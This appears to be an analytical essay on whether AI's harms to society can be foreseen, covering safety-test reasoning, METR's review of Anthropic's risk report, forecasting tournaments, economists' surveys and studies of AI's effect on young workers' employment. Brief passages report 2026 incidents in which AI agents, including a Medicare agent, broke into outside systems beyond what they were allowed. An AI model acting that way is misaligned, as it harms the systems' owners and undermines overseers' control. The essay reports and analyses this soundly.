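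Agreement of this kind provides less reassurance than it seems to. Suppose someone starts with a 20% suspicion that the risk is high. A set of tests returns the verdict "low" 99% of the time when the risk is low, but also 90% of the time when it is high. After a verdict of "low", the suspicion should fall only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.99} \approx 18.5\%$$

If the tests missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same verdict would lower the suspected chance of high risk to about 2.5%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a test's ability to detect danger matters as much as its result. A model's limited ability is also a reason for confidence, but only until models improve.

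Anthropic's February report argued that the danger from models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold is of little use as an early warning if experts with internal data cannot tell, months later, whether it has been crossed.

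### Why a company might profess ignorance

Sceptics have good reason to ask what companies gain from such warnings. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the June essay appeared just as Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost a trillion dollars. Warning that a product may soon transform the world also advertises how powerful it is. Scientific American observed that Anthropic was one of the fastest-moving companies even as it told others to be ready to slow down.

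Claiming ignorance can also deflect blame, because "nobody could have known" is a useful defence under the negligence law that Rane describes. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, recalls that the company told Congress in a letter that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter. The configuration error was real, but it explains only how the models reached outside systems, not why they then broke into them.

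Amodei replied to Calvin by listing safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. The blogger thezvi reprinted the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, after it had built stronger safeguards. Its filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise their looser ones. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to pay for these measures. Thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced the decision in several cases. Amodei himself acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision.

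Some of the warnings come from people who have left the companies. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". People who resign may have grievances or new careers to promote, but they are no longer helping to sell the company's product.

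Outside evaluators are another possible answer to the sceptics, although their independence is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, though it made no redactions. According to Scripps News, METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models. These weaknesses are serious in a regulator, but they are less damaging to METR's criticisms, because a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have told the public that the company's evidence was inadequate. They are a stronger reason to discount METR's agreement that the risk was low.

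A company's sincerity can't be judged from its motives alone, because its incentives conflict. Alarming statements can attract investors and make rivals look reckless, while reassuring ones keep customers and regulators calm. Checking which statements have independent support is more useful. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they could not fully predict how their models would behave, and the incidents and METR's reviews support this.

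A claim that nobody can foresee AI's harms needs more scrutiny when the speaker has information that others lack. Scripps News notes that most details about AI's risks come from the companies themselves, and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates of how fast the company was improving its models. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* likewise reports that companies still do much of the testing internally. Outsiders therefore know less than developers, and disclosure could close part of that gap without new research.

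### From a model's behaviour to its effects on society

Surprising behaviour by a model does not show that its effects on society are unknowable. A perfectly obedient model could still put hundreds of thousands of call-centre staff out of work, because obedience helps make it a good substitute for them. The Medicare agent surprised its makers but, as far as anyone has found, caused little direct damage.

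Predicting damage to society depends most on predicting a model's behaviour when the model's own actions could cause the damage, for instance if an agent broke into the computers that run a power grid. Few human decisions come between the act and the harm in such a case, so a developer who cannot predict the model's behaviour cannot predict the damage either. The incidents of 2026 are direct evidence that developers are poor at foreseeing this kind of damage. They are much weaker evidence about unemployment or public knowledge, which depend mainly on what employers, voters and readers do.

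Safety tests hardly address those slower effects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, so a rating of "low" on these catastrophic risks is not a forecast about jobs. The company says it cannot predict the economy, and its tests provide no evidence for or against that claim.

A Financial Times column about the June essay, reprinted in The Irish Times, had to get its estimates from other sources. The International Labour Organization had put 3.3% of the world's jobs in its category of highest exposure to generative AI. The technology investor Vinod Khosla was certain that AI would do 80% of the valuable work in 80% of all jobs, faster than most people believe. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a job can be exposed to AI without being replaced by it.

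## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Estimates like these deserve about as much trust as their makers' past accuracy justifies. Most public predictions about AI are too vague to check. Forecasting tournaments try to fix this by asking questions with definite answers. The organisers collect a probability from each participant, wait for the outcome and score everyone. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave a 2.3% chance to an event that then happened scores $(1-0.023)^2$, or about 0.95, and the worst possible score is 1. Someone who said 50% scores 0.25. A single bad score may be due to bad luck, which tends to even out over many questions.

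### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) for a tournament about threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting in four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped changing their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

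By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. On three standard tests of language models, experts had given the scores that were reached a probability of 21.4% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 43.5% for QuALITY. Superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%.

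If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four occurring, and the experts' figures a 1-in-500 chance. But they were not independent, because the same general improvement in AI systems contributed to all of them, so it is fairer to count one large mistake than four. That mistake was about how fast AI would improve, which matters for almost every other question about AI.

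By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost far less than it did. These outcomes depend on whether companies invest and build, much as AI's effects on society depend on who adopts it, so adoption may be hard to predict even for skilled people. The evidence for this is limited because it comes from only two questions about climate technology.

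Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, though, they failed to beat two rules that need no expertise: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the present trend will continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

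The organisers also examined whether people's accuracy in short-run forecasts was related to their beliefs about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results give no reason to trust forecasters who were more worried about those risks over those who were less worried, or the reverse. This is perhaps unsurprising, since predicting the price of hydrogen two years ahead is a different skill from judging how a civilisation might end.

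The AI results all concerned benchmarks and other signs of technical progress, not harm to society. Questions that come closer to measuring harm, such as what share of people in rich countries work or look for work, will not have answers until 2030.

### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

In a later survey, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict AI's capabilities and impact at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, helped analyse the answers. The last column below shows the actual change divided by the change the median forecaster expected, so 1.0 means the forecast was exactly right.

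| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Everyday computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
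| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The two forecasts at the bottom, which concern the world outside the laboratory, were the least accurate. This is partly because a percentage score can't go above 100, which limits how far a forecast can fall short, while revenue has no upper limit.

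Neither the ceiling nor the explanations that Epoch AI considered account for the whole error in the revenue forecasts. The starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's share of it came from August 2024. By that December, the companies' combined revenue was running at about $6.4 billion a year. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

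Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They still underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, and they overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Some of those who forecast the most public concern had expected job losses and fears about safety to increase it within the year.

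Four more questions concerned the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did. Epoch AI says this was because they underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training. This error was mild, since three in ten events with a 30% chance should happen. The fourth question, about persuasion, went unanswered because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

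A risk rating describes what a model could help somebody do. No biological attack took place, so the underestimate concerned a dangerous capability rather than actual damage. The only impact questions with scores are therefore those on revenue and public concern, and neither measures harm. Revenue reflects how widely people buy a product, whatever its effect on them, and the poll measures public attention to AI.

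Epoch AI suggests that the impact forecasts were worse partly because forecasters had less high-quality data to extrapolate from, which better record-keeping could fix. The call-centre example points to a problem that is harder to fix, because each extra estimate about human behaviour in the chain adds error. Two questions are too few to decide between these explanations. Neither exercise has yet scored a forecast of damage that AI did to society, so the record doesn't show whether people can foresee such damage.

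### Two older predictions about jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they first judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and applied it to 702 occupations, using official descriptions of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one requires. They counted an occupation as high-risk if the model gave it a probability of automation above 70%.

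Over the next ten years, American employers added about 20 million jobs. That doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually disappear. They had made a capability forecast, but much of the public read it as an impact forecast. Their method had a serious weakness, because it treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. In 2016, three economists writing for the OECD looked at individual workers' tasks instead and put only about 9% of jobs at high risk. Both estimates describe the same technology, and nearly all of the difference comes from how the researchers divided up work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) still calls Frey and Osborne's framework the standard baseline for classifying occupations by their exposure to automation, which is a more modest use than predicting unemployment.

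In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals kept training and hiring radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades famous predictions, counts this one as a miss. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and found only one correct, but it picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how well careful forecasters do.

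Hinton predicted what software would be able to do, and from that predicted what would happen to radiologists. He was partly right about the software, which did learn to spot many abnormalities on scans. But it did not follow that radiologists would no longer be needed, because they also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility. Following his advice to stop training radiologists would itself have done harm. A radiologist needs years of training after medical school, so a country that had closed its training programmes in 2016 would have been short of specialists for years after noticing the mistake.

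### What economists expect from rapid progress

It is too early to check the most detailed forecasts of AI's economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The researchers paid the participants, who spent about eight hours on average on the questionnaire.

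The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. Under rapid progress, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. The descriptions covered only what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents had to judge how far laws, customs and practical difficulties would limit its use.

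Each respondent gave odds for the three scenarios, forecast the US economy, and then forecast it again assuming each scenario came true. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

The economists' median overall forecast was growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, against a recent average of 2.4%. To explain why large improvements in AI could have so little effect, they pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to hold growth down.

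Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected the economy to be growing 3.5% a year by 2050. The median economist also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023, and 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62%. People who work on AI expected faster growth, 5.3% a year, and a similar fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, to 54%.

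Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the missing workers to AI. They reasoned that participation would fall by 2.8 percentage points even with slow AI progress, largely because of ageing, and by 7 points with rapid progress. The 4.2-point difference amounts to about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they rounded down. They warn that the two scenarios may differ in more than AI, so the figure is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

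Ten million people leaving the workforce could be a disaster, or it could be more like early retirement. The same economists expected inflation-adjusted median household income in 2050 to be about $100,000 under rapid progress, compared with $93,000 in their overall forecast. Neither figure shows who would lose work or whether anyone would compensate them.

Respondents also gave a low figure and a high figure, each with a 10% chance that the true value would lie beyond it. The economists' median low and high figures form an 80% interval. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives intervals for 2050 under rapid progress of 1.0% to 7.0% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation. At today's population, the participation interval spans about 42 million people. The low end for growth is well below the present rate, so the typical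 economist thought that very capable AI might come with slower growth than today's.

Those intervals reflect a typical economist's own uncertainty and leave out most of the disagreement between economists. When Karger and colleagues pooled everyone's forecasts, the range for participation widened to about 45–65%, with a roughly one in seven chance that it would fall below 45%.

The central forecasts warrant caution, partly because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. The forms also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased answers towards that data.

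### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares published forecasts and concludes that forecasters disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. If Cunningham is right, better forecasts of AI capabilities would resolve most of the disagreement. Karger and colleagues tested his conclusion with their survey and reached the opposite one.

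Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or about how fast the economy would grow with or without it. In a hypothetical example of the first kind, two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid progress and 4% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, so their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%. In a hypothetical example of the second kind, both give rapid progress a 10% chance, but one expects growth of 2% without it and 3% with it, while the other expects 3% and 5%, so their overall forecasts are 2.1% and 3.2%.

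To see which pair real economists resembled, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's low, middle and high figures. They used each person's odds to work out what that person must expect if progress is not rapid. Then they pooled all the curves and measured the total spread as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A variance can be split into parts that add up to the whole. For the economists, the parts were as follows.

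| Source of the spread | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own doubt about the result in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists' different forecasts for the same scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Not knowing which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists' different odds for the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between people, and the value in the second is more than fifty times that in the fourth. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%, and rapid progress adds roughly one percentage point to their growth forecasts for 2030, so moving from 7% to 20% changes an overall forecast by about 0.13 points. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of the growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread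 of 1.6 points.

The method somewhat understates disagreement about AI. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios because respondents gave low and high figures only for rapid progress and for their overall forecasts. The economists disagreed most about the odds of slow progress, with the middle half of their estimates running from 17% to 60%. But the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress were 2.0% and 2.6%, so moving 43 points of probability from one to the other changes the overall forecast by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Karger and colleagues also note that two people may picture different machines when they read "rapid". They think this mattered little, since most of the written explanations that departed from the scenario made the same change, assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

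A more important limit is that few of the economists who took part thought rapid progress likely, so their odds could not differ much. Cunningham compared published forecasts, some of which start from very different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Both findings could be correct for the people they describe.

The first row bears most directly on the claim that nobody can know the extent of the damage. Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty, which news about AI would not remove. The standard deviation of the pooled growth forecast for 2030 was 1.49 percentage points. Ruling out rapid AI progress would reduce it only to 1.36. Learning that rapid progress was certain would raise it to 1.98, because economists are less sure about the effects of very capable AI than about those of ordinary AI.

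### Forecasts that events overtook within months

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began with 339 experts. About once a month, it surveys the experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Some of the panel's forecasts about AI capabilities became outdated very quickly.

In the survey's fourth wave, at the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post pointed out that this was five of 15 problems, so the result is less precise than it looks, but the model still reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

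Something similar happened in the survey's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists predicted the longest software task that a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time an expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that this was already within the range of the forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

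The same survey wave repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists rated it on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. Most people changed their rating by less than a point. These changes are small compared with the surprises about AI's capabilities, which fits the finding that experts do not expect advances in capability to have an impact quickly.

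A high rank on this scale could mean great benefit or great damage. Over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States overall, compared with 42% of the public. Yet about two-thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. This forecast of societal damage will be hard to score because no official statistics track how well people form such relationships.

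One of the panel's forecasts about jobs is much easier to check. In both 2019 and 2023, people with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies. By late 2025 the share was 7%, and the median expert expected it to stay near that level until 2040. Some panellists blamed AI for the drop and others blamed the wider economy, so even an accurate forecast would not show whether AI was the cause.

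### Catastrophes, shared mistakes and missing questions

Forecasts of AI catastrophe seem to contradict one another sharply, partly because they define "catastrophe" differently. In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports experts' estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 from the ninth wave, apparently in answer to that question.

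Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got far higher estimates from 272 experts in 37 countries. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems that acquire dangerous capabilities, according to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*. Even if governments and companies took sensible precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11%.

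For the MIT panel, though, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The other survey's threshold was ten per cent of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. These definitions are very far apart on the curve that Kaplan and Garrick used to define risk, so a person could consistently give 20% to the first and 0.3% to the second.

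The MIT figures are harder to reconcile with each other. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

The categories overlap, so the experts don't necessarily believe anything so extreme. If the same events counted under every category, the total could be as low as 21.5%. Readers have to judge for themselves where the chance of at least one catastrophe falls between those two numbers.

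Loose wording also makes forecasts harder to compare. The institute's post cites Dario Amodei's 25% chance of things going "very badly" as a chance of human extinction. But some of the disagreement is real. According to insider.gr, the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Different definitions can't explain the gap between that estimate and a 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2050.

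Scoring forecasts will not settle such disputes soon. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance, another gives it 10%, and a reader trusts them equally. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 0.997 to 0.9, so the reader's trust should shift from 50–50 to about 53–47. If there is a catastrophe, the scores will matter little.

Opinion polls don't show how accurate forecasts about AI have been either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This is good evidence that they are worried, but a preference is not a forecast that can be checked against what happened.

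AI may improve forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The institute uses a group of leading models to produce running estimates of catastrophic risk. But governments usually need answers to conditional questions, such as how many people will lose their jobs if a product is permitted, compared with how many will if it is not. When the institute tested AI on such questions about a year before the post, it did much worse than on ordinary ones. It has improved since, but specialists consulted for the post thought it still trailed the best superforecasters.

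Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence than it appears, because they may share an error that taking a median does not remove. Every group in the study by Karger and colleagues, from economists to the public, had a median growth forecast for 2030 of 2.4% or 2.5%. They may all be right, or they may all have started from the same data. In 2022, late 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress. The AI Digest respondents, who followed AI closely and had high expectations for it, forecast benchmarks more accurately but made a large shared error about revenue.

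Surveys also cover only the harms that somebody thought to ask about. The AI Digest questions included risk ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy, but even perfect answers would not have warned of the Medicare breach. Organisers prefer questions that will have a clear answer by a fixed date, so they tend to ask about test scores rather than things like public knowledge. A question about total deaths, however, includes causes that nobody imagined when writing it, much as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category does.

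No single measure covers slower damage equally well. Karger and colleagues came close by asking about average life satisfaction, which Americans rated at 6.7 out of 10 in 2024. Economists expected it to still be 6.7 in 2050, or 6.5 if AI progress is rapid. But a 0.2-point fall in the average could mean that nearly everyone is slightly less satisfied, or that one person in ten has dropped by two points.

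## What has been measured since AI came into use

The Collingridge dilemma assumes that a technology's effects become clear once people use it widely. ChatGPT has been public for four years, so there has been time to see whether this is true of AI. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 70,000 adults for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In most OECD and G20 countries, 60% to 75% of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it for work every day.

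Employment is the best place to look for early damage, because governments count jobs every month but keep no comparable record of public knowledge or trust.

### The national figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026. Economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4%, its lowest since January 2025, as 178,000 people left the workforce. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) explains that the country may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because baby boomers are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving.

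These figures show no large job losses, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the bank's estimate that AI was slowing payroll growth by about 25,000 jobs a month where it replaced workers and adding about 9,000 where it helped them. The net loss of 16,000 a month would come to about 190,000 a year. The government's latest revisions removed 78,000 jobs from September and October, an average of 39,000 a month. *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (Missoula Current, 2026) reports that the payroll company ADP, which counts workers somewhat differently, found a gain of 76,000 jobs for November. That is 82,000 more than the official figure, so an effect of 16,000 would not stand out in any single month.

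### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Counting the layoffs that companies blame on AI seems more direct. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports the bank's count for May 2023 to October 2026, along with its estimate that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above the industry's trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from the construction jobs would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the layoff figure counts announcements, while the construction figure is an estimated departure from a trend over a different period. It is also unknown how long the construction jobs will last.

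AI was the stated reason for 208,000 layoffs over 42 months, or about 5,000 a month. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in total in October 2026, so if that month was typical, AI was the stated reason for about 0.3% of layoffs.

The reasons companies give for job cuts are unreliable, however. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted 38,579 attributed to AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. These swings more likely reflect when large companies announce cuts and how they explain them than changes in AI's ability to replace people. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review by economists at Stanford University, notes that some companies seem to have cut staff to free up cash for AI investment, or because they hired too many people after the pandemic. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out vacancies that employers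 decide not to fill.

Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports on an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in several countries. It found that 11% of firms using AI had reduced their workforce in the past year, compared with 12% of firms not using it. Of the firms that made cuts, 9% said AI had played an important part, or about one in a hundred AI-using firms. These figures are reassuring, but if growing firms are more likely to adopt AI, their growth could hide the jobs it replaces.

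### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals can also hide a loss that falls on one small group. In August 2025, three Stanford economists reported such a loss among young Americans, and they have since extended their data to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used ADP's payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall, compared with keeping pace, is

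$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

It had been 15% by the same measure in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay barely changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI instead of using it as an aid.

The same study found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy, and the two findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in exposed jobs at the start. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the missing jobs would amount to at most

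$$0.10 \times 0.57 \times 1.10 \times 0.19 \approx 1.2\%$$

of the sample's employment in 2022. A loss that is severe for one group of graduates can therefore be almost invisible in the national unemployment rate.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern. Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used government records that link employers to employees. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, early-career employment fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, compared state by state, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers.

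*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), the newest study of graduates, examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, because that year's graduating class might be the first to meet widespread use of AI at work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. This result differs from those of the payroll studies but doesn't refute them, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. It is evidence against the more alarming claim that AI is leaving large numbers of graduates with no work at all.

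The gap also seems to be larger in the ADP sample than it is nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in ADP's records. In the Census Bureau's large household survey, the gap was only 2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The two sources differ on education, health and public administration but match closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. The finding is therefore much firmer for those office-based industries than for the whole economy.

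### Why the same labour market supports opposite readings

Researchers can't observe the United States without AI, so they compare employment in jobs that are more and less exposed to it. The gap between the two groups measures how many jobs AI has eliminated only if AI doesn't affect employment in the less exposed group. Suppose 100 young people work in each group. If AI eliminates ten of the exposed jobs, and the ten people who would have held them find work in the other group, the groups number 90 and 110. Employment in the exposed group is then 18% lower than in the other, although total employment hasn't changed. If AI instead eliminates ten jobs in each group, there is no gap, although 20 jobs are gone.

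Reassuring comparisons have the same weakness. SIEPR's review found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 among the least exposed, and took this as a sign of a generally weaker labour market. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argued that AI was probably not to blame because unemployment had risen for young people both with and without degrees. Both may well be right, but unemployment could also rise in both groups if office workers who lost out to AI took jobs that others would have had.

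Interest rates are the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in young people's employment. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, point out that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023. Companies across the country are unlikely to have reorganised around an unreliable chatbot by then.

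They also explain why a general slowdown would hurt the young most. Imagine a profession with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, which hires nobody for a year and lays nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay level because younger colleagues keep ageing into them. Any hiring freeze, whatever its cause, would produce a loss confined to the young.

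Iscenko and Curto Millet work for Google, which benefits if people believe AI is harmless to jobs, but their timeline is based on evidence others can check. It explains the start of the decline better than its continuation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it was almost unchanged when they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Tucker estimated that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment.

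The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI fell from 18% to 9%. This adjustment rightly removes a separate cause if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, but it removes part of AI's own effect if AI is good at exactly what universities teach. The payroll records aren't enough to tell which is true.

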